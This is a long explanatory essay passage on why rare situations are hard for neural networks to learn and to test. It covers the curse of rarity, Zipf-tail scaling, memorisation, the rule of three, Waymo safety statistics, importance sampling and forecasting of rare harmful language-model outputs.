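Rare examples have little weight in training, and Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, engineers at the University of Michigan, argue that the signal the network receives from them is also noisy. They call this problem the "curse of rarity". They stated it as a theorem in a 2022 preprint and published a revised version in Nature Communications as *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024).

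They divide driving into normal events and critical ones, such as crashes and near misses, which make up a fraction ρ of the data. They assume that the gradients from normal events average out to zero, so only the critical events show which way the parameters should move. One estimate of the gradient averages over all n examples. The other averages over the same n examples but sets the gradient of every normal example to zero. Both estimates are correct on average, and the theorem compares their variances.

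Let Y be the gradient for one parameter on one example, and μ its mean. The variance per example is E[Y²] − μ² for the first method. For the second it is E[Y²·1_B] − μ², where 1_B equals 1 for critical events and 0 for normal ones. This can't be larger than the first. To say how much smaller it is, Liu and Feng add an independence assumption:

E[Y²·1_B] = ρ · E[Y²]

In other words, squared gradients are as large, on average, for normal events as for critical ones. The second variance is then ρE[Y²] − μ², which is at most ρ(E[Y²] − μ²), or ρ times the first, so using all the data makes the variance at least 1/ρ times as large. If one example in a million is critical, a developer who uses all the data needs at least a million times as many examples to estimate the gradient equally well.

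The millionfold figure depends heavily on the independence assumption. If a is the mean squared gradient for normal events and b is the mean for critical ones, the inflation is roughly 1 + a/(ρb) when ρ is small. With ρ at one in a million, the inflation is about a million if a = b. It falls to about 100 if normal gradients are typically a hundredth the size of critical ones, which makes a/b 1/10,000, and to about 2 if they are a thousandth the size.

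Liu and Feng say that one of their theorem's two assumptions holds best at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. The other assumption is that the gradients from normal driving average out to zero, which they don't do before the network has learned normal driving. Their average gets closer to zero as the network improves, and if each situation has one right answer, the individual gradients also become small. The two assumptions therefore tend to hold at opposite ends of training. Liu and Feng are right that neither has to hold exactly, but the size of the effect can still shrink from a million to almost nothing.

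The theorem suits the researchers' own application better. They trained simulated cars to provoke accidents in order to test a driverless car, and ordinary driving contains almost no information about how to provoke one.

They also argue that the difficulty comes from rarity, whether or not the distribution is long-tailed. This is correct for any one critical event. When there are many rare types, the shape of the distribution matters because it determines how much of the total failure rate those types account for.

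### Noise from common situations

The curse of rarity would fade during training if common situations stopped producing large gradients once the network had learned them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, give a reason these gradients might stay large. Both work for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

Many common situations have more than one right answer. A driver can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but each recording shows only one choice. Suppose a network has correctly learned that drivers go each way half the time. A recording of a driver going left still pushes the network's parameters towards "left", and the next recording may push them back. These pushes cancel on average, but they never stop, and their sum behaves like a random walk.

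Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua work out the effect on rare types using a network with one hidden layer and d-dimensional inputs. In their data, 90% of examples belong to a single common type, and each of these examples is labeled by a coin flip. The other 10% are spread over many rare types with Zipf frequencies. Each rare type has a fixed label, chosen at random, so knowing one type's label doesn't help predict another's.

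For a rare type with frequency p, learning means moving one particular combination of parameters in the right direction. After T training steps, the type has appeared about pT times, and each appearance pushes the same way, so the signal is proportional to pT. The common examples push at random. In d dimensions, a push in an unrelated direction overlaps with the one that matters by only about 1/√d, and T random pushes add up to √T times one push. The noise is therefore about √(T/d), and

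signal / noise ≈ pT / √(T/d) = p · √(Td)

The network can learn the type reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, which requires

T ≈ 1/(d·p²)

A type that is ten times rarer therefore needs 100 times as many steps. It also needs ten times as many appearances, because the network learns a type only after it has appeared about pT = 1/(dp) times. With d = 10,000, a one-in-a-million type has to appear about 100 times, and a one-in-a-billion type about 100,000 times. For types more common than 1 in d, the noise is no obstacle, and they only have to appear for the network to learn them.

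The rest of the derivation follows the one for the unseen share. With a Zipf exponent s above 1, the types beyond rank k have a total frequency ε proportional to k^(1−s). The type at that rank has frequency p proportional to k^(−s), which is ε^(s/(s−1)). Putting this into the formula for T gives

T ∝ 1/(d · ε^(2s/(s−1))), or ε ∝ T^(−(s−1)/(2s))

This exponent is half the one from coverage alone, so the factor by which data must grow for each nine is squared. A tenfold cut in error takes 10^(2s/(s−1)) times as many steps, which is 10⁴ for s = 2 and 10¹⁰ for s = 1.25.

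| Zipf exponent | Exponent, coverage alone | Exponent, with noise | Data for the next nine, coverage alone | Data for the next nine, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100 times as much | 10,000 times as much |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1,000 times as much | 1 million times as much |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100,000 times as much | 10 billion times as much |

### How well the noise argument holds up

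Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have a commercial interest in the conclusion, but their derivation is explicit enough to check. They use the conclusion to warn against relying on end-to-end learning and more data, and then refer readers to Mobileye's own way around the problem.

One weakness is that, in the solution Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give for the constructed network, the hidden units that handle rare types switch off whenever a common example comes in. A unit passes no gradient while it is off, so common examples cannot disturb it. The random walk can therefore continue only while these units still respond to common examples. They may do so early in training, but the article gives no estimate of how long this lasts.

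The argument also depends on labels being ambiguous. It applies to imitating human drivers or predicting the next word, where several answers are often acceptable. It applies much less to recognising objects, because a photograph of a stop sign almost always has the same label.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua go too far when they speak of "information-theoretic limits". Each rare type in their construction has a fixed label, so a program that stored every example would need only one of each type. Their network needs more because all types share one set of parameters, which is trained by gradient steps. A different training method, or a network that keeps rare cases separate, might not need the extra examples.

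In the best test on language models, Huang and colleagues trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial tasks at controlled frequencies. One task was to compare two arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order. The larger models learned this task at much lower frequencies than the smaller ones. They also did well on pairs they had not seen in training, so they had learned the order and not just the examples.

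The team then measured how closely the gradients from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the rare task, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In a model with 20 million parameters, the overlap averaged 0.10 and varied by about 0.09. In one with a billion parameters, it averaged less than 0.0001 and varied by about 0.02. Ordinary text therefore does interfere with the rare task, because it has plenty of ambiguity, but it interferes much less in a larger model. This fits the d in the formula for T, but not a further conjecture by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua that the problem gets worse in large modern networks. However, Huang and colleagues mainly varied the width of their models, not the depth.

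Huang and colleagues also varied the spacing of the examples. When training simple networks, they withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missing examples at once, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. The narrow networks learned something from each burst but lost it before the next, while the wide ones kept enough to build on. Bursts also made learning harder for a language model. A developer who counts only how many rare examples a dataset contains may therefore overestimate what a small network will learn from them. The experiments did not cover extremely rare tasks, so they cannot show whether the required data grows as 1/p².

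Wang and colleagues found some evidence against noise as the main explanation. When they repeated a run with different random seeds, the same tokens dropped at nearly the same time. If a random walk were obscuring the rare tokens, one might expect the timing to vary more. But the noise could still cause a predictable delay that depends on its average strength, so this result does not rule the explanation out.

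There is independent evidence that the amount of data needed to learn a weak signal in text grows with the inverse square of the signal's strength. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, studied how much text a model needs before it can use a word n places back. The correlation between words at that distance has to stand out from the sampling noise, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tokens, so a correlation a tenth as strong takes 100 times as much text. From this and one other measured property of text, they predicted how fast the loss would fall as data grows, and the prediction closely matched models trained on short stories and on Wikipedia articles. However, the weak signal in their theory is a long-range correlation, not a rare situation, and the noise comes from having a limited sample.

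Developers can also reuse data, since T counts training steps, not distinct examples. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that the first few passes over a dataset help almost as much as fresh data, including for a simple model with Zipf-distributed inputs. The benefit then levels off, although larger datasets can be repeated more times before it does. Reducing the need for fresh data by a factor of four or so helps, but not much when the next nine takes 10,000 times as many steps.

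### What the measured exponents show

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also cite measurements. They report that under the "Chinchilla law" for language models, error falls as T^(−α), where T is the amount of data and α is below 0.1. At α = 0.1, cutting error a hundredfold takes 10²⁰ times as much data.

The paper that introduced the Chinchilla model gives a different number. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula

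L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The data exponent is 0.28, and a hundredfold cut in the last term takes about 14 million times as much data, not 10²⁰. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to another collection of text, with the two exponents forced to be equal, and got 0.35. The factor is then about 470,000.

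The figure below 0.1 probably comes from an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which found a data exponent of 0.095 and a parameter exponent of 0.076. Its formula has no constant term like the 1.69, which represents the loss that no amount of training can remove, because several words could often come next. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the two sets of exponents belong to different formulas and are not expected to match.

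The two papers agree quite well about the loss itself. If the data for a very large model grows from one billion to ten billion tokens, the loss falls from 2.93 to 2.34 under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a drop of 20%. The law of Kaplan and colleagues also gives 20%. However, the part of the loss above 1.69, which is the part that learning can remove, falls by almost half. An argument about how fast a system can learn concerns that part, so 0.28 is the more relevant exponent. This correction weakens the Mobileye article's most dramatic number, but 14 million times as much data is still far more than most developers could collect.

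An exponent of 0.28 could come from coverage alone if s were about 1.4, or from the noise formula if s were about 2.3. Nobody knows the right s for the situations that language consists of, so the exponent does not show which is responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat s = 2 as typical of natural language, but for word frequencies s is about 1.05. At that value, the noise formula gives an exponent of 0.024, and each additional nine would need 10⁴² times as much data. Language models improve far faster than that, so either single words are the wrong types to count or the formula underestimates the rate of improvement. The exponents also describe average loss, in which rare failures have little weight, so they can't show how quickly those failures disappear.

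### Memorising single examples

Image classifiers often fit almost every example in their training data, including odd and mislabelled ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a long tail makes this memorisation necessary. Textbooks traditionally treated it as a fault, because a network that memorises exceptions may miss the general pattern.

Suppose a dataset of n photographs contains exactly one bird of an unusual kind. If that kind has a frequency of about 1/n, similar birds will turn up again, and remembering this one will help. But the kind may be so rare that another will practically never appear, or the label may be wrong. The learner can't tell which from a single example. In a long-tailed distribution, the kinds with frequencies near 1/n together make up a substantial share of future inputs. To get them right, a learner has to memorise all its one-off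 examples, including the useless ones.

Feldman calls an example memorised if the network gets it right after training on it but would probably get it wrong otherwise:

memorisation = P(correct, trained with the example) − P(correct, trained without it)

Feldman then shows that each one-off example a learner fails to fit adds a certain amount to its expected error. With 50,000 types, n = 50,000 examples and a Zipf exponent of 1, this amount is about 0.47/n. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, and by the Good-Turing estimate, about 17% of new inputs belong to types the learner has not seen. If there are ten equally likely labels, a guess is wrong 90% of the time, so even the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%. A learner that memorises none of the one-offs has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher, or about 22%.

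The theory assumes that nothing else in the data helps with a one-off example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested how often this is true of real photographs. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, each time using a random 70% of the training images. This let them compare, for every image, the networks that had trained on it with those that had not.

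About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing an equally large random set. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, even though they included outliers and labelling errors. But the difference is less than one point, so this result alone provides modest support.

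Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which memorising a training image clearly affected how the model classified one test image. They found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had such an effect. In most pairs, the two images looked obviously alike, as the theory predicts. This also limits the value of memorisation, since each memorised image mainly helps with a few others that closely resemble it.

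These results show that a network can learn from a single example by memorising one photograph, which might seem to contradict the noise argument. Noise is less of an obstacle here because photographs mostly have one correct label and networks of this kind normally train on the same images many times. A language model deals with more ambiguous data and often reads a document only once, so it is less clear that it can learn as much from a single example.

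The evidence for language is more limited. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test Feldman's theory on language tasks. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts similar work as support, but warns that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that a network may be able to combine rare things it has memorised, which would make them useful for more than near-copies. The experiments by Huang and colleagues also suggest that memorising helps, since the larger language models remembered rare examples long enough to learn the rule behind them. But Huang and colleagues did not remove memorised text and measure the loss in accuracy, as Feldman and Zhang did with photographs.

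If the theory is right, any method that limits memorisation should reduce accuracy most where unusual examples matter most. Feldman cites training with differential privacy, which protects people's data by limiting how much any single example can influence the network. It reduced accuracy on handwritten digits, which vary little, from 99.2% to 98%, and on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. Some of that loss may come from the random noise that private training adds to the gradients rather than from the lack of memorisation.

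## How to measure failures too rare to see in testing

Developers cannot tell from the training data alone which rare types of input a network has learned, so they have to test it. Testing has the same problem as training, because a rare failure may never occur during the test. But a test without failures still rules out high failure rates, and a longer test without failures rules out lower ones too.

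### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails on each input with probability p, independently of all the others. The chance that it gets through n inputs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−np) when p is small. The highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test is the one that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system handles n test inputs without a failure, statisticians have 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 3/n. This is called the rule of three. It holds because, if the rate were higher, fewer than one such test in 20 would finish without a failure. After 3,000 inputs without a failure, for example, the rate is probably below 0.1%.

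Demonstrating each further nine of reliability takes ten times as many test inputs without a failure. This holds for any input distribution, because the rule depends only on the total failure rate and not on how many types of failure there are. Reaching a nine can take far more data than demonstrating it. With a Zipf exponent of 1.5, each nine takes 1,000 times as much training data as the last, but only ten times as much testing.

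A test with failures gives a weaker bound. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. A developer who fixes a failure and then counts the test as failure-free assumes that the fix worked and broke nothing else.

The rule also shows when a clean record suggests an improvement. A car that had no crashes is probably safer than a human driver if a human would have had about three over the same distance, but if a human would have had only one, the car may just have been lucky.

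### How many miles it takes

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

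Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. Let λ₀ be the human death rate per mile and λ the car's. Over n miles, the car's deaths average λn, with a standard deviation of √(λn). Human drivers would cause (λ₀ − λ)n more deaths on average, and this difference has to stand out from the random variation. For 95% confidence, and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, the difference must be about 2.49 standard deviations:

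(λ₀ − λ)n = 2.49 · √(λn), so n = λ · (2.49/(λ₀ − λ))²

Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 11 billion miles of driving to show that a car has a 20% lower fatality rate than human drivers, and 215 billion miles to show that the rate is 5% lower. Showing an improvement in more common kinds of harm, such as injuries, takes far less driving.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
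|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| No worse than humans, if the car has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than humans, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. That is right for small improvements, but large ones are much easier to prove. If a car's true death rate were 80% below the human one, about 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of passing the test, even with one or two deaths on the way. (This figure comes from exact Poisson probabilities, because the formula above is unreliable when there are so few deaths.)

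### What fleets can settle now

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2026) put the pace at more than 4 million miles a week, so the fleet must have passed 275 million in early July. That does not settle the question of deaths, because 275 million miles is enough only if there are none. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Even one death raises the distance required to about 435 million miles. The human death rate has also changed, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022. That rate would lower the requirement to 224 million miles without a death, or about 350 million with one.

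The choice of benchmark causes more trouble than either correction. The national death rate includes motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers cars on the surface streets of five urban areas. Crash rates vary so much from place to place that Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average. The units also have to match. National totals count a collision between two cars as one crash, but each driver's record includes it. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet's record counts crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the crash rate would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

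Waymo has driven enough miles to settle the comparison with local human benchmarks for several kinds of crash. Its figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,000 crashes with injuries over the same distance, 440 in which an airbag went off and 58 with a serious injury or a death. Waymo's cars had so many fewer of each that chance cannot explain the difference. The comparison is still unsettled for rarer kinds, such as head-on crashes in which an airbag went off. Human drivers would have had 13 of these, and Waymo's cars had nine. A fleet exactly as good as human drivers would have nine or fewer about one time in six.

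Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026), it does not yet have enough miles to separate them. In some cities, it also has too few miles to show whether its cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In Atlanta, its cars had driven 5.4 million miles by the end of March without a serious crash. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 over that distance, well short of the three needed for 95% confidence that Waymo's cars are safer. A fleet no better than human drivers would have had no serious crashes 30% of the time.

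### Correlated failures and software updates

These calculations treat every mile as an independent trial. But cars that run the same software don't fail independently, because a situation that one car can't handle will probably cause the others to fail too. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides in several cities at once over problems at construction sites.

A hypothetical fleet drives 200 million miles a year. It has no ordinary crashes, but about once every five years a certain kind of storm makes 100 of its cars crash in one evening. That averages 20 crashes a year, or ten per 100 million miles. If the crashes were independent, the chance of a year without any would be about one in 500 million. Because they happen together, 82% of years have none. After such a year, the rule of three would put the crash rate below 1.5 per 100 million miles, but the true rate is almost seven times that.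 Adding cars to the fleet would not make up for having too few years of data on storms.

Test sets for chatbots can have the same problem. Suppose a developer takes 100 questions, rewords each in 30 ways and gets 3,000 correct answers. If all the versions of a question succeed or fail together, the test has only 100 independent questions, and the failure rate could be as high as 3%, not 0.1%. If the versions are only partly correlated, statisticians divide the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between them. Even with ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 answers count as about 770 independent ones.

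Software updates also complicate measurement because they change the system being tested. If Waymo released a new version every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. That is plenty for testing injury rates, but a month without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 17 per 100 million miles, or 16 times the 2013 rate for human drivers.

To get a tighter bound, a company has to pool the miles of successive versions. The result is an average over versions that are mostly no longer in use. It applies to the current version only if the updates did not make the car worse, and mileage alone cannot show this when a failure is too rare for any single version to encounter. The assumption can be wrong, because retraining can make a network fail on rare types of input it once handled. Regression tests, in which developers replay old problem scenes to each new version,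 can catch some of these failures, but only for problems the developers already know about.

### Importance sampling

A developer who cannot drive enough miles to measure rare failures can use importance sampling. This means simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the difference.

Suppose a car ahead brakes violently on one trip in 10,000, and the car under test crashes on 1% of those trips and never otherwise. Its crash rate is then one per million trips. An ordinary simulation would need 100 million trips to produce about 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%.

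Now let the simulator make the car ahead brake violently on half of all trips. In 20,000 trips there will be about 10,000 such events and 100 crashes. Violent braking is 5,000 times as common in the simulation as on the road, so each crash counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimate is

100 × (1/5,000) / 20,000 = 1 in a million

The answer and its precision are the same as before, with 5,000 times fewer trips.

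Let p(x) be the probability of a situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulation. The method weights each failure by p(x)/q(x). The expected value of the weighted average is the true failure rate, as long as q(x) is above zero wherever a failure can happen.

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the car also crashes on one in a million trips without violent braking, perhaps because of a fault nobody suspects. The true rate is then two per million. The simulation includes only about 10,000 trips without violent braking, so 99% of the time it shows no such crash, and the estimate is half of what it should be. In the other 1% of cases, it includes a crash with a weight of about 2 rather than 1/5,000, and the estimate jumps to about 100 per million. Importance sampling saves work if the developer has a good idea of where the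 failures are. If that idea is wrong, the result can look precise while missing much of the risk.

### Testing cars in simulated traffic

Real traffic has far more variables than this example, so researchers use programs that search for dangerous situations. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated about two kilometres of a Californian motorway with six cars. A neural network drove one car, and the other five imitated human drivers from government recordings of traffic on the same road.

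The team measured danger by the shortest time to collision during a run. Their program simulated a batch of runs, picked out the most dangerous, made the next batch's starting conditions and driving styles more like theirs, and repeated. The program learned to box in the test car and to speed up the cars behind it. The resulting simulations contained 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulations did.

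That gain is modest. For one of the rarest events, with a probability of about one in 100,000, the standard error from 100,000 runs fell from 14 to 9 per million. O'Kelly and colleagues had limited how far the other drivers could depart from normal behaviour, partly to keep them realistic and partly because extreme weights make the arithmetic unstable.

The instability gets worse with longer runs and more cars. The weight of a run is a product of ratios, one for every decision the simulator alters. If it alters hundreds of decisions, some products are enormous and most are close to zero, so a few runs determine the estimate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by altering very few decisions. Its simulated drivers behave normally nearly all the time. At critical moments, one of them may make a hostile manoeuvre,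 such as cutting in, with a probability learned by a neural network. To address the curse of rarity, the team discarded the uneventful moments when training that network.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the hostile traffic raised the crash rate from 0.16 per million tests to 3,200 per million. Feng and colleagues needed 91,000 tests with hostile traffic to estimate the true rate to within 30%, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million needed in ordinary simulation. The reduction in tests was smaller than the 20,000-fold rise in the crash rate because the crashes had unequal weights. The team then put a real car on two test tracks and fed it virtual traffic. This took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million on each. Across all the experiments, the method was roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

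Feng and colleagues describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning only that the estimates agree with those from a much longer run of ordinary simulated traffic. If the simulated traffic differs from real traffic, both estimates will be wrong in the same way. The difference can be large, since the drivers that Chen and colleagues simulated never crashed when the drivers' errors followed a normal distribution. A developer who relied on such a simulator could get a very precise but incorrect crash rate.

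The simulator also limits which kinds of failure a test can find. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that divides a driving scene into six layers, but their method covers mainly two: the shape of the road and the movements of other road users. The other four include weather, road signs and temporary changes such as roadworks, so a hand-held stop sign is outside the test. The team suggests adding more layers, but that requires data on how often each condition occurs, which is hardest to collect for rare conditions.

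Within those limits, simulated and track tests can expose a bad driver quickly. Some of the same researchers later tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). They estimated that it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills, and the team found previously unknown unsafe scenarios. A simulator does not have to be very accurate to reveal a thousandfold difference, but it needs to be much more accurate to show that a good system is 20% better than human drivers, because a 20% error in the simulated traffic could reverse the result.

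### Rare questions and rare answers

Language models have a second source of rare failures because they normally choose each word partly at random. The same query can get a good answer 9,999 times and a bad one the next time. Let p(x) now stand for the probability of a bad answer to query x. A model that fails on one answer in a million could have p(x) = 1 for one query in a million and zero for the rest, or p(x) = 0.000001 for every query. A tester has to find a query that fails in the first case, but can use any query in the second if they ask it about a million times.

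The second case also matters for a model with no especially weak spot. If a million users each send one query with a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, the chance that at least one gets a bad answer is 63%.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used p(x) to predict failures that had not yet happened. A small test may produce no bad answers, but some queries will have come closer to producing one than others. The worst query in a test of 1,000 is usually closer than the worst in a test of 100, and researchers can extend this trend to larger numbers of queries.

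To get a straight line, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the chance of exceeding a high score falls exponentially. With constants a (which is negative) and b,

ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the worst score to expect among n queries. By definition, P(score > Q(n)) = 1/n, so

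−ln n = a · Q(n) + b, which gives Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The worst score is therefore linear in ln n, with a slope of −1/a. (The published formula has the wrong sign in front of b.) In terms of p, this means −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

For example, suppose that the worst of 100 queries has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. Testers who ran only 1,000 queries, and probably saw no bad answers, could then predict that a deployment with 100,000 queries would include one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

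Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and compared the forecast with the worst query in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That share was 72% over a wider range of sizes, including tests with only 100 queries.

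The wider set of forecasts had an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error in the probability was less than 0.02. Of all the forecasts, 34% were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error because it gives developers false confidence.

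The team also tried a bell curve fitted to the scores of all the test queries. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. It did even worse at predicting how many queries would exceed a given danger level, where it was typically off by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000, compared with 6 or 7 for the straight line. More test data made the forecasts worse, probably because a curve fitted to all the queries mostly reflects the ordinary ones. As with power laws and lognormals, two curves that both fit the common cases can give very different estimates for the rare ones.

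Most of these experiments replaced p(x) with the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. The chance of any harmful answer is higher, since there are many ways to word one. In a smaller experiment, the researchers estimated the chance of a useful harmful answer by sampling many answers to each query, and the typical error was only a factor of 1.5.

The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but the distribution shifts as users find new uses for a model and attackers change their approach when one fails. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this, but they are too optimistic in suggesting that forecasting for billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line over six powers of ten, and they checked it over three at most.

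### Measuring rare answers

The method needs good estimates of p(x), but getting them by asking the same question thousands of times takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much testing a single answer can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests and had another model judge the answers. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but rose only to 63.9%, a difference between the models that did not show up when each gave only its most likely answer.

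The model could reach 74.0% even if it rarely gives harmful answers, because a request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer will produce at least one in 10,000 attempts 63% of the time. Likewise, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would put 63% of requests in the harmful group even if every answer were harmless. The judge was probably more accurate than that, because the lowest-scoring model, Olmo-3-7B, reached only 17.9% on the same test. If the judge makes mistakes equally often with every model, false alarms can account for at most 17.9% of requests, and most of the increase for Llama is real.

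Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate these probabilities from fewer answers. They sampled answers from an altered copy of the model that gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 with 500 answers.

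The check is weaker for the rarest answers. The comparison figures came from 10,000 ordinary samples, which would contain only about one harmful answer if such answers had a probability of one in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. One published estimate is five in a trillion, which nobody could confirm by sampling.

The chance of a rare harmful answer can also depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one request to Llama, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in 7 million for the original to one in 700 for the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to how often users will get harmful answers.

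The researchers then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the requests at random, so most questions probably had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but not whether it can predict the effect of new questions. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single answers, not on long conversations or the work of agents.

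### Types that nobody sampled

A system's total failure rate is the sum, over all types of situation, of how often each type occurs times how often the system fails in it. A simulation estimates only the part of this sum from the types its designers included. More runs make that estimate more precise, but it still omits failures in every other type, however often that type occurs on the road.

Real driving includes the types missing from the simulator, but it puts only a loose limit on their crash rate. Suppose a simulator gives a rate of one serious crash per 100 million miles, accurate to within 10%, and the car has also driven 10 million real miles without one. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 30 per 100 million miles, and nearly all of it could come from the missing types. The forecasts for language models have a similar gap. The worst query in a billion may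 be of a kind absent from the first thousand, in which case the line fitted to those thousand can't predict it.

Good-Turing can estimate how often unseen types will turn up, but not how much harm they will do. The harm depends on what the types are, and a developer cannot estimate it for a type they have never encountered or imagined. If a car misreads a hand-held stop sign once in ten million miles, as in the earlier example, testing in a simulator without hand-held signs would produce an estimate of zero harm from this error, and a ten-million-mile test drive would have a 37% chance of missing it.

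## Driverless cars: what happened as the fleets grew

Waymo's driverless cars crash far less often than human drivers do on the same streets, but they have driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and along closed freeway lanes. Although few of these failures hurt anyone, they have done more than crashes to limit where the company can operate.

### How often the cars crash

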